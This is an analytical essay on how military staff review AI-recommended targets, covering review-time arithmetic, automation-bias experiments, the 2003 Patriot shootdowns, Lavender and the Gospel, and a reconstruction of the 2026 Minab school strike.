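Forty-three minutes per target allows under nine minutes per check if reviewers must establish five things in turn: what the building is, whether the coordinates are right, whether the building is on the no-strike list, how many civilians an attack would harm, and whether the attack would be lawful. The time per check falls to about six and a half minutes if reviewers lose a quarter of their shifts to meals, handovers and waiting for replies. Doubling the list to 2,000 targets, which requires no reviewer's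 agreement, halves all these times.

Reviewers could give doubtful targets more time. If they spent 30 minutes on each of 900 well-documented sites, they would have 162 minutes for each of the 100 doubtful ones. This is a far better use of the same staff if they can tell which sites are doubtful. As with optional vetting, an ordinary-looking building with a wrong label would probably go unnoticed, in this case among the 900.

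The number of specialists matters as much as the total number of staff. CENTCOM's civilian harm mitigation team, which maps civilian presence around targets, had shrunk from ten people to one by the time of the war, according to CNN reporting cited in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). On the invented schedule, ten people could give each of 1,000 targets about 22 minutes, while one person could give each about two. The team may never have looked at every target, but one person can look closely at very few.

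Once an operation is under way, targets arrive continuously. If 20 reviewers each need 40 minutes per target, they clear 30 targets an hour. If 40 arrive every hour, the queue grows by ten an hour and reaches 120 by the end of a 12-hour shift. To keep up, the commander can bring in seven more reviewers, drop ten targets an hour, or cut the review time to 30 minutes per target.

If the commander does none of these, the reviewers will probably shorten the check themselves, because everyone can see a growing queue but not a skipped question. The written procedure may still require 40 minutes of work, but a commander who demands 40 targets an hour from 20 people has in effect ordered a 30-minute check, and should answer for that order even if no document contains it. A reviewer can fairly say that a longer check was not practicable, but the person who set the pace has a much weaker claim to that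 excuse, at least when the target was a building and could not move.

### Where the saved time goes

The best argument for speed is that machines can take over work that involves no judgment. CSIS reports that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that before such tools his colleagues spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing them. Staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. According to an account in Breaking Defense, teams of seven could process only 15% of the drone footage they received, and the rest was thrown away. Some of the discarded footage may well have shown civilians going in and out of a building, and a force that can search all its footage has a better chance of sparing them.

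Cukor's percentages are a recollection and not a measurement, but they show what is at stake. In a 40-minute check, 3% is 1.2 minutes of analysis. Suppose software cuts the gathering time by 30 minutes, so that a reviewer can finish the same job in ten. The 20 reviewers then have several options:

| Time per target | Targets cleared per hour | Analysis per target |
|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes, without the software | 30 | 1.2 minutes |
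| 40 minutes, with the software | 30 | 31.2 minutes |
| 20 minutes, with the software | 60 | 11.2 minutes |
| 10 minutes, with the software | 120 | 1.2 minutes |

With the 20-minute check, the force handles twice as many targets as before and thinks about each one for nine times as long, so speed and care are not always opposed. CSIS similarly argues that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It can, but a force could also use the same software to clear four times as many targets with no more thought about each than before, and the software does not determine which of these happens.

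Staff spend the saved time on scrutiny when something other than staff time limits the number of targets, such as a short list of sites, a shortage of missiles or a firm minimum time for each check. If too few reviewers had been the limit, and superiors judge the headquarters by how much it strikes, staff will spend the time on more targets until they reach another limit. Walker named ammunition as the limit for Asgard. The published ambitions also favour more targets. The American one is 1,000 decisions an hour, and the British one is a "tenfold increase in lethality" over ten years. Neither includes a target for minutes of review.

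Attacking more targets leads to more mistakes even if checking gets no worse. If 1% of approved targets are wrong, a force that attacks 100 makes one mistake and a force that attacks 1,000 makes ten. To keep the number at one, staff would have to cut the error rate to 0.1%. Chris Cole of the campaign group Drone Wars UK told Computer Weekly that faster targeting decisions "will inevitably mean more civilian casualties". That is a reasonable prediction for any force that uses the saved time to attack more targets, but "inevitably" is too strong, because a force could use all of that time for checking, and a quicker campaign might end sooner.

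Missile defence is different because a crew with seconds to respond cannot slow down. A commander has to decide in advance where friendly and civilian aircraft will fly, which objects the system may fire at, and when to switch on its automatic mode. The lack of time is a sound argument for machine speed against incoming missiles. It doesn't justify the same speed for targeting in general, though people sometimes use it that way, because being listed in a database doesn't show that a building is a threat in the way that flying towards a base shows that a missile is.

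### Limits to fix before an operation

Pressure is greatest once an attack is imminent, so a commander should set limits on pace well before then. The most useful limit is a minimum review time for each type of target. It must count only the minutes a person spends reviewing the file, because a file can wait six hours in a queue and then get two minutes of attention. The minimum can be long for fixed sites but needs to be shorter for mobile targets. For missile defence, the commander should set conditions for automatic fire instead of a minimum review time.

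Reviewers can easily evade a minimum time per target by leaving one file open while working on another, so the commander also needs to cap the number of targets per reviewer. If a reviewer can spend nine hours of a 12-hour shift on files, a 40-minute minimum allows 13 targets. Twenty reviewers would then need four days for 1,000 targets, and finishing in three days would take 26 reviewers. These figures are also invented, but a planner who has worked out the real ones can tell a superior how many more reviewers or days a larger target list would require, while there is still time to change the list.

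In some emergencies, keeping to either limit would be wrong, so a named officer must have the power to waive it. That officer should not be responsible for delivering the target list, since an officer judged on the list would have a strong incentive to grant waivers. The waiver should state which targets it covers, for how long and why. Without a waiver, a target that would exceed the limit has to wait. For mobile targets, someone on duty at the time must hold this power, or the target will be gone before anyone finds the right officer.

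A writer on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, imagines a commander with 90 seconds to approve a strike that an ally's AI has recommended, and a lawyer with 30 seconds to advise. The writer argues that published Australian doctrine doesn't yet specify the standard that commander must meet, and proposes that units write their own procedures. These would include a second approver for riskier strikes, such as those with a high estimate of civilian harm. They would also set the threshold for requiring a second approver, that officer's rank and the longest delay the extra check may cause.

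A cap on delay makes sense for a launcher about to drive away, but on its own it only keeps the process fast. A commander also needs to set a minimum time for review, or the second approver may have time to do little more than agree. The Cove also suggests five questions for the lawyer to ask the commander, the last of which is "If you had ten more seconds, what would you ask before authorisation?" If the commander has an answer and the target is a building, there is seldom a good reason to skip the extra ten seconds.

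A president or a defense secretary can still demand 1,000 targets in three days from a staff of 20 and get them, but someone with the authority to waive the limits has to sign a waiver accepting that reviewers will have less time per target than the limits require.

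## Checking a recommended target, and how the check fails

A commander who requires 40 minutes per target gives each reviewer time to find a mistake, but the reviewer may spend that time confirming what is already on the screen.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose software labels a building as an ammunition depot and an analyst has to check the label. The analyst needs time and access to the photographs and reports behind the label. At least one piece of evidence should come from a source the recommendation did not use, because rereading the same report can only reveal what that report contains. The analyst must know what depots look like from above and which other buildings the software tends to mistake for them. They must also be able to refuse to confirm the label without being penalized for it.

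Others have drawn up similar lists. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, asks governments to give operators enough training, time, authority and institutional support to evaluate a recommendation critically. Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) proposes testing whether operators can explain a recommendation, have time to assess it and are free to reject it. The explanation must cover the software's weaknesses, such as an inability to tell a fighter with a weapon from a civilian with a shovel. Neither list includes independent evidence, so an officer could satisfy both and still approve a strike on a school if the only record lists it as a depot.

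An inspector can ask about each of the five conditions, but should also check the answers against records, because people who skip steps under pressure may not notice or may not admit it.

| Condition | Question for the reviewer | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How long did you work on this file, and what did you leave out? | Logs of active minutes per file |
| Access to evidence | What did you look at besides the label, and how old was it? | Whether the reviewer opened the original images and reports |
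| Independent source | Which fact came from a source the software had not used? | Where each document got its information |
| Competence | What does this software often get wrong? | Training records and results on test files |
| Power to refuse | When did you last reject a target, and what happened next? | Rejection rates, overruled refusals and later performance reports |

A reviewer who has never rejected a target may have been careless or may have received a good list. An inspector can tell which only by knowing how many errors the list contained.

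### Deferring to the software

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A reviewer may act on a wrong recommendation, for instance by approving a strike on a bus that the software has marked as a missile launcher. The reviewer may also fail to look for a danger, such as a school next to a targeted depot, because the software raised no alert.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) measured the first kind with a simulated drone mission, testing 135 students in a laboratory and 423 American adults online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, and each photograph was marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants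 could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but its opinions were actually random, and it contradicted participants half the time.

When the robot disagreed, the students changed their identification in 58% of cases and the online participants in 67%. The students' accuracy fell from 72% before they heard the robot to 54% after it contradicted them, and the online participants' accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. When the robot agreed, people who kept their answer became more confident by about 16 percentage points, although agreement from a random source is worthless as evidence. The robot's humanlike manner made little difference. A plain machine that gave its opinion in a text box still changed people's minds in 65% of cases.

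The students had to rely on a fleeting memory of the marked photographs, which they could not look at again. On average they were about 55% confident in their first answers, and someone that unsure has a reason to defer to a partner who might know better. An analyst with a label and a few seconds is in roughly the same position, while one with 40 minutes and the original images is in a much stronger one. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military procedures. They also found that the students showed some restraint, as they were less likely to reverse an answer of "civilians" than an answer of "enemies".

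*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment on which people are most easily swayed. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. An AI or a human analyst, described to participants as either extensively tested or still in training, then suggested an answer that was right or wrong at random. Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice.

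People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer when an AI advised them. The chance rose to 25% for people with a moderate amount and fell to 16% for those with the most. If staff behave the same way, a short introductory course could make some of them more deferential, and a force would need to train them well beyond that level. People who had identified every practice aircraft correctly also followed the AI less often than those who had identified none.

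The 23% figure is not comparable with the results of the drone experiment, because it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant, who then had no reason to switch. Some of the switches were also improvements. The study is therefore better evidence about who changes their mind than about how often AI advice leads people to make mistakes.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education. The cadets' trust in the AI matched its actual usefulness better than the civilians' did. This is encouraging, and of the participants in these experiments, the cadets are the most like the officers who will approve targets. But a survey with a median completion time of 12 minutes doesn't reproduce the conditions of three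 weeks on night shifts in a strike cell, and the researchers accept that they can't prove military training caused the difference.

Better software may also weaken the check. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more errors of this kind with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. As an invented example, suppose 10% of a tool's recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of these errors, so 2% of all recommendations are wrong and get through. An improved version is wrong only 2% of the time, but the reviewers relax and catch just 30% of its errors. The share of recommendations that are wrong and get through falls only to 1.4%, although the software makes one-fifth as many errors. Shoker and Dorsey add that developers often tune language models to keep users engaged, which can encourage deference.

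People can also be too suspicious of a machine. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. An order to distrust software would therefore prevent some mistakes but cause others.

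Officers may also distrust the wrong part of a system's output. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, participants often doubted that a machine could understand morality, and none described following its advice blindly. But one participant called it "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice". An officer with that attitude would resist the system's advice that a strike is proportionate but accept its identification of the building as a depot. If the identification is wrong, the officer's caution about moral advice comes too late to catch the error.

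### The Patriot shootdowns

Twice in 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down allied aircraft after their software misidentified them. On 23 March a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because its flight path fitted the criteria. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide and believed they were firing in self-defence.

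The British military's inquiry found that the classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the threat Iraq posed. The crew's training had focused on recognizing threats, with too little attention to false alarms. The battery also lacked communications equipment that would have shown the crew more of the surrounding airspace.

On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. This time the system had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. Horowitz and Kahn describe each accident as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and continued because the organization normally relied on the automatic settings.

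The crew that fired at the Tornado performed a second check, but getting no reply could mean either an enemy missile or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The crew could easily take it as confirmation of an enemy missile. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's equipment had probably failed. The crew could hardly have investigated further in the minute they had. The people who chose the classification criteria, planned the training and deployed the battery without its full communications had much longer to prevent the mistake.

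### What tiredness does to doubt

Fatigue can make people worse at judging how well they are doing a task even when they can still do it. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) studied 36 active-duty US military personnel trained to find threats on the sea floor. Participants stayed awake for more than 24 hours and searched sonar images in four sessions. In one session, while still alert, they worked without software assistance. In the other three, software highlighted possible threats, but it missed some and flagged some harmless objects.

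Using the software, the participants stayed equally accurate as they tired. But their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right, and they trusted the software less. Since nobody searched without the software while tired, the experiment can't show how much the software contributed to their steady accuracy. Still, the participants were trained personnel doing a realistic version of their own job, so this result is easier to apply to real staffs than the result of the students' drone mission. The main difference is that finding an object on the seabed is simpler than judging what a building is for and who is inside.

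Many procedures rely on analysts to send doubtful targets for a second look. If a tired analyst can no longer tell which targets are doubtful, they will confidently approve a school that has been wrongly labelled as a military target. Supervisors could instead assign second looks based on the type of building, the age of the evidence and how long the analyst has been on shift.

### Scores that look like probabilities

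Software often attaches a number to its recommendation. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* gives the example of a system that reports a "59% chance of attack", and points out that a soldier may not know whether this is enough to justify lethal force. The number might not even be a probability, because a model's score often measures how closely a case resembles the examples used to train it. A soldier can treat a score of 70% as a 70% chance only if someone has checked many cases with that score and found that the software was right in about 70% of them. The overconfident Air Force targeting tool described earlier would have failed this test badly.

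A score that passes the test still needs interpreting. If 100 people each have a 70% chance of being fighters, about 30 of them are not fighters. Under Additional Protocol I, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. The treaty gives no percentage, so software can't settle how much doubt is acceptable.

Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* shows how a score can replace evidence. Airwars, which records civilian casualties, made this illustrated story with the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI's effects on the public. The characters are fictional, but Airwars says advanced militaries already use the technology the story describes, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. The project is openly critical, and AI Now Institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain with Airwars* (2026) presents it as an account of militaries handing life-and-death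 decisions to flawed technologies.

In the story, an army is watching a disused community centre. A phone enters the area and sends a text that includes the words "launching soon", according to translation software. The analyst doesn't speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable. Records link the phone to a 30-year-old man named Christo. Another program rates his likelihood of belonging to the enemy army at seven out of ten, the lowest score that counts as membership.

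The analyst has three minutes to review the reasons. About 20% of Christo's Instagram followers and 30% of his Facebook connections belong to that army. He has called its members six times in two weeks, and cameras have recorded him near one of its bases three times. Two of his posts seem to support that army, while two others seem to support his country's military. The analyst runs out of time, skips the rest of the evidence and confirms the rating. Drone footage then shows four people loading crates onto trucks, and the analyst recommends a strike before the convoy can leave.

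The contacts and calls could both result from a single fact, such as Christo having grown up with people who later joined the army. If a program adds them up as separate signs of membership, it counts that fact more than once. A reviewer could notice this in three minutes if the screen grouped the evidence by its likely cause, but not if it showed a list of items under a 7 in large type. The story is invented, so it illustrates how this failure might happen but is not evidence of how often it does.

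### Several signatures, one record

Officials often defend a strike by listing the people who reviewed it, but a long list is little assurance if each person trusted the others. An analyst may approve a doubtful file because a lawyer will see it next, while the lawyer assumes that the analyst has verified the facts. The commander then sees two approvals and adds a third. Suppose five reviewers rely on each other so much that each catches only 20% of the errors. About 33% of wrong targets would get past all five, slightly more than the 30% that would get past a single careful reviewer who catches 70%.

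Diligent reviewers can also all miss the same error if they rely on the same record. With independent checks, one reviewer might notice a playground in a new photograph, another might find a school's website, and a third might hear from someone who knows the street. If 100 buildings are wrongly labelled and five independent checks each catch half of the errors that reach them, only about three errors get past all five.

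Now suppose that all five reviewers read the same database entry for each target. Fifty of the 100 entries contain a visible contradiction, such as a "depot" with a sports field, and the first reviewer catches those. The other 50 look correct to all five reviewers, however carefully they read.

| After check | Wrong targets left, independent checks | Wrong targets left, same record |
|---|---|---|
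| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 50 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 50 |

The real figure could be higher than 50, because an entry may contain no contradiction to find. In practice, checks usually fall between the two columns. Either way, if a new photograph replaced the fifth reading of the entry and exposed half of the remaining errors, it would cut them from 50 to 25, which no number of further readings could do.

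To find out which column a staff is closer to, an inspector has to trace each document back to where its information came from. A target folder, a map label and a lawyer's summary may look like separate sources when they all repeat one entry that somebody made years ago. Human reviewers also validated the strike at Minab, apparently using outdated intelligence. The next section covers the information they had.

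### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known allegations of hurried checking concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, a news site run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, published an investigation of a system called Lavender, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and had marked as many as 37,000 as suspected fighters. Early in the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% correct. According to the officers, the army then gave sweeping approval to use the list. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

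If the sample was representative, a 10% error rate would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. The officers said the errors included police and civil defence workers, fighters' relatives, and people who had the same name as a fighter or had acquired a fighter's old phone. Most of these people could be men, so checking that a target was male would have missed them even if every officer had done it perfectly. The length of the list doesn't explain the haste either. Fifty people working 12-hour shifts could have spent 20 minutes on each of the 37,000 names in about three weeks.

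The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings as targets. In an earlier +972 investigation from November 2023, intelligence sources said it let the army produce targets far faster than before. Common Dreams' *Israel Accused of Using AI to Pick Iran Targets* (2026) repeats one source's description of the result as a "mass assassination factory" that put quantity before quality. The article also reports analyst Trita Parsi's claim that AI led Israel to bomb a park in Tehran because it was called "Police Park". He appears to have inferred AI's role from the name, but a hurried person could also have mistaken the park for a police site.

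The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that attacking it would be lawful. In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues call the reports of seconds-long checks "likely incorrect". Citing a 2024 Washington Post report, they write that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that human commanders had accepted.

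That explanation doesn't rule out short checks, because commanders can both accept a low threshold and leave little time for review. The military's denial conflicts with the officers' account of what Lavender was for, but its statement about the rules could be true even if some officers ignored them. Outsiders have not seen the system's logs, so they can't establish how many checks took 20 seconds, in which units or over what period. They also don't know how staff decided that a name in the sample was correct, or how many of the 37,000 people the military attacked. The six officers' accounts are serious evidence that rushed approvals happened, but they can't show how common they were.

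### Is human judgment still central?

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI supports, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The witness list in the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) names people from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. It names nobody from the Pentagon or a software supplier whom the commission could have asked how often reviewers reject a recommendation.

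Matthew Fecteau, a US Army officer writing for Global Security Review, disputes the claim that forces approve strikes in seconds without meaningful review. He says analysts and lawyers still check targets, and Army doctrine leaves the final approval to a commander.

Doctrine is good evidence of what a force requires, but not of what a tired reviewer with 60 files waiting actually did. Fecteau himself warns that recommendations can create an "aura of probabilistic certainty" that encourages agreement, and that people may come to confirm the model's logic instead of challenging it. Both sides therefore accept that a person approves the strike, and disagree mainly about how often that person really checks the recommendation. The US military could help settle this by publishing its rejection rates and median review times, which would reveal little about any particular target.

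In *Maven's dawn* (November 2026), an analysis for Airwars of early US use of targeting AI in Somalia, Shabibi reported that civilian harm had increased and that he found no evidence the AI had reduced it. The increase after the software arrived doesn't prove that the software or careless checking caused it, since the choice of targets or the number of strikes may also have changed. But the finding counts against assuming that a person with better software will automatically spare more civilians.

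### Remedies and the evidence for them

Reviewers could record their own judgment before they see the software's. Holbrook and colleagues recommend testing such measures, citing an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which similar prompts to think first reduced overtrust in AI advice about planning healthy meals, a very different task from choosing targets. Participants in the drone and aircraft experiments gave their own answers before they received advice, and many still abandoned correct ones. Recording a first judgment will therefore help more if the procedure uses it. When it conflicts with the recommendation, the file could go to a second reviewer who sees the evidence but neither conclusion, so that the first reviewer can't resolve the conflict simply by adopting the software's answer.

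Showing the age of the data is easy, and it lets a reviewer question an old photograph that looks new. No published experiment appears to have tested whether it improves targeting decisions. The date on the screen must be when someone last observed the building, not when someone last edited the file, because an edit may add no new evidence. Commanders can also ignore a date, as they reportedly ignored database warnings before the Iran war. A stronger version would block approval of a fixed site whose evidence is older than a set limit until staff obtain a new image or a named officer signs an exception.

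A force could also assign one reviewer to try to disprove each recommendation. For the supposed depot, the reviewer would look for signs of a school, such as children arriving in the morning, and report both what they searched and what they found. Objecting is less awkward when it is someone's duty. There seems to be no direct test of this role in targeting either, and experience elsewhere is mixed. Israeli military intelligence set up a devil's advocate unit after the surprise attack of 1973, but Hamas still achieved surprise in October 2023. A reviewer who reads the same database entry as everyone else will miss the same errors, so the reviewer needs access to other sources and the power to hold a strike until someone answers the objection.

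Planted test cases have the best indirect support. Staff would add files with known errors to the review queue, such as a clinic labelled as a barracks, and count how many the reviewers catch. Smith and colleagues cite research showing that people stop searching too soon when what they are looking for is rare. Wrong recommendations become rare as software improves, and planting errors would make them more common in the queue. The planted errors would also make the tool seem less consistently accurate, which should reduce the complacency that Kahn and colleagues describe. The method is practical, since the sonar experiment used artificial threats embedded in real images of the sea floor.

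No one has tested whether planted cases would make targeting staff catch more genuine errors, but they would at least measure how well the check works while it is in use. If 20 reviewers each receive one planted error per shift for 20 shifts and catch 240 of the 400, the commander knows that the check misses about 40% of errors of that kind. The cases have to vary, or reviewers will learn to recognize them. Some must contain errors that the main record does not show, because otherwise staff could score well while relying on a single database. The software must remove every planted case before the approved list reaches a launch crew, and a separate person must confirm that none remains.

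## The Minab school strike, step by step

On the morning of Saturday, 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. The US military has not published its inquiry into the strike. Outsiders can check the satellite images and the names of the dead, but almost everything known about the American targeting process comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, CNN and other outlets.

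The war had begun, so the school was sending children home when the missiles struck. Airwars (2026) collected accounts from survivors and families, many of whom said parents had half an hour or less to fetch their children. A teacher in the schoolyard said the first explosion came at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said that the principal had moved pupils into a prayer room after the first missile, and that the second hit that area.

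Airwars counts at least 157 dead, all identified by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under. In April, the Minab county prosecutor lowered the official toll from 168 to 156. His count included 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents and an unborn child. Higher figures still circulate, including 168 children and 14 teachers reported by Iranian state media, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, and at least 175 dead in a U.S. Senate letter of 13 July 2026, signed by 25 Democrats. State media may have mistaken a total for the number of children, since 168 was also the prosecutor's earlier figure for everyone killed. The Airwars and prosecutor's counts are better evidence because they are based on names. News reports often call the school a girls' school, but 73 of the 120 pupils in the prosecutor's count were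 boys.

### A school in a military file

The school building was once part of the base, and a satellite image from 2013 shows a single compound. By 2016 a fence separated the school from the base. Just Security, a site that publishes legal analysis, reports that during those years the watchtowers also came down, three public entrances opened, and someone painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink.

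The fullest account of the strike is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation that draws on officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. It says the walls and entrances were completed in 2017, based on commercial images. An image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch, rows for assembly and play markings on the ground. A satellite image from December 2025 appeared to show people playing in the yard, according to a summary of CNN's reporting by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

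In February 2026 the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the military's main target data, still listed the building as part of the base. An analyst could have prevented the strike years in advance by correcting that entry, but would have needed a recent image to compare with the old one and a reason to look. Analysts often have no such reason, because a building that enters the database as a possible target may not be reviewed again until someone considers attacking it, as a former senior defence official explains in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*.

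Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said on 19 May that the inquiry was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base, according to Stewart and Zengerle (2026) of Reuters. This explains why US forces attacked the compound but not why they hit the school, which kept its legal protection even if the base was a lawful target. Under the 2015 no-strike instruction, analysts would have had to map the school separately, like the clinic near the depot.

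### The note from 2019

In 2019 an intelligence analyst examining possible targets in Iran noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, and the remark never reached a commander. Staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years without updating the database. Bloomberg attributed all of this to unnamed people familiar with the inquiry in a June report, which the Los Angeles Times carried as *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

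It is unclear whether the analyst wrote the word "school". Bloomberg refers to remarks about changes at the site, while the senators' letter, summarizing press reports, describes a note that a naval facility appeared to have become a school. The wording matters because a later reader might have dismissed a note that mentioned only, for example, a new wall and gate, but would have had no excuse for ignoring one that mentioned a school.

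The official database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering changes by hand. DIA is replacing it with a more automated system, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), which is years behind schedule. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the GAO pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020, that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one, and that some target data for Syria were 10 or 20 years old in the mid-2010s. When Bloomberg asked DIA about the flaws and the delay, a spokesperson spoke only in general terms about its analysts' thorough work.

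The 2019 analyst came closest to preventing the strike at this stage, but needed a way to turn a remark into a correction. Linking the two systems would have provided one, as would a rule that a comment about a building's use stays open until the person in charge of its MIDB entry accepts or rejects it in writing. Under that rule, every later reviewer would also have seen an unanswered question about the building.

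### A very large first day

In late February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. Officials from the inquiry told Bloomberg that the order left less time to finalize targets. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on CENTCOM's list because planners wanted to paralyze Iran's military before it could respond. The Minab base was one of the fixed sites that analysts had not rechecked in time.

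The warnings about old intelligence that senior commanders reportedly bypassed appeared in both MIDB and MARS, according to three unnamed sources in CNN's July report. Actualno, a Bulgarian news outlet that summarized the report, adds that a site with such a warning could be added to the strike list only with a senior officer's approval.

This was probably the best chance to prevent the strike, because an officer with the authority to act received a notice about old information. The officer needed one current satellite image and an analyst to examine it. Without these, the officer could still have left the building off the first day's list, though this would have meant losing some surprise.

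How blameworthy the approval was depends partly on how many records carried a warning. If most did, the warning on this building would not have set it apart for the officer, and heeding every warning would have meant telling Washington that the target list would be much shorter. A commander can still tell Washington that. Nobody has said publicly how many warnings there were, who approved the Minab entry, or whether that person approved entries one at a time or in bulk.

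The officials in Washington who set the size and date of the attack could have reduced the first wave or delayed it. They needed a count from CENTCOM of the targets nobody had rechecked to know that they should do so.

A commander could also have requested the optional vetting, but it is unclear whether anyone at CENTCOM did. One former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign, according to The Decoder. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven in its early years, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs.

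### What staff expected of Maven

The school entered the Maven Smart System under its old classification, along with other potential targets, and came out as one of those recommended for the first day. Preparing lists of proposed targets, which includes judging how well each one serves the aims of the operation, used to take staff hours. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of that work in several minutes with Maven, according to people involved in the inquiry. That figure describes how fast staff assembled the list, and nobody has published how long anyone spent checking what this building was.

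The inquiry officials said some CENTCOM personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. Because Maven combines more than 150 data inputs in one place, a user could reasonably but mistakenly assume that the software had compared them.

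A training officer, or one of the Palantir employees who keep the software running inside CENTCOM's headquarters, could have corrected this belief by telling staff in one sentence that Maven did not check the age of a record. But they would first have had to discover that staff believed it did, which is one reason to test software together with its users.

Bloomberg's account of these expectations is hard to reconcile with CNN's report of the warnings. If the databases already marked the records as old, nobody needed Maven to discover it. Perhaps the warnings appeared in the databases but not on the Maven screen, or senior officers saw them and didn't tell the staff who worked on the list. The first explanation would suggest a failure by whoever connected the systems, and the second a failure by the officers. An investigator could find out by reconstructing what each person's screen showed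 in late February.

### The reviews before launch

People reviewed the targets again shortly before the attack. Reviewers normally check a list in the last 24 to 48 hours to confirm that the targets are legitimate, according to former military officials quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Military lawyers also scrutinize CENTCOM's lists. A reviewer who notices something odd can have software compare old and new satellite images in fine detail, but the former officials did not know whether anyone had requested this for Minab. CENTCOM officers used the outdated DIA data to produce coordinates for the missiles, according to two sources cited in CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* who had been briefed on the early findings.

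These reviewers could have noticed only what their imagery showed, and reports differ on its age. CNN's sources said some of the intelligence was more than ten years old, while The Decoder, citing The New York Times, says the imagery was seven years old. Both could be right, since an older file can contain a newer image. An image from 2013 would have shown one undivided compound and given a careful reviewer nothing to question, but one from 2019 would have shown the wall, the separate entrances and the playground, which the reviewers would have missed. Either image would have been far older than the 90 days that the 2015 instruction normally allowed for estimating civilian harm.

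A current image would have given any of these reviewers grounds to stop the strike. An internet search might have been enough, since the school had been online for years and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. A lawyer who saw only a file labelling the site a naval facility had no legal reason to object. A planner who saw only the same file had no reason to think about school hours, although the same mistake made at night would probably have destroyed an empty building.

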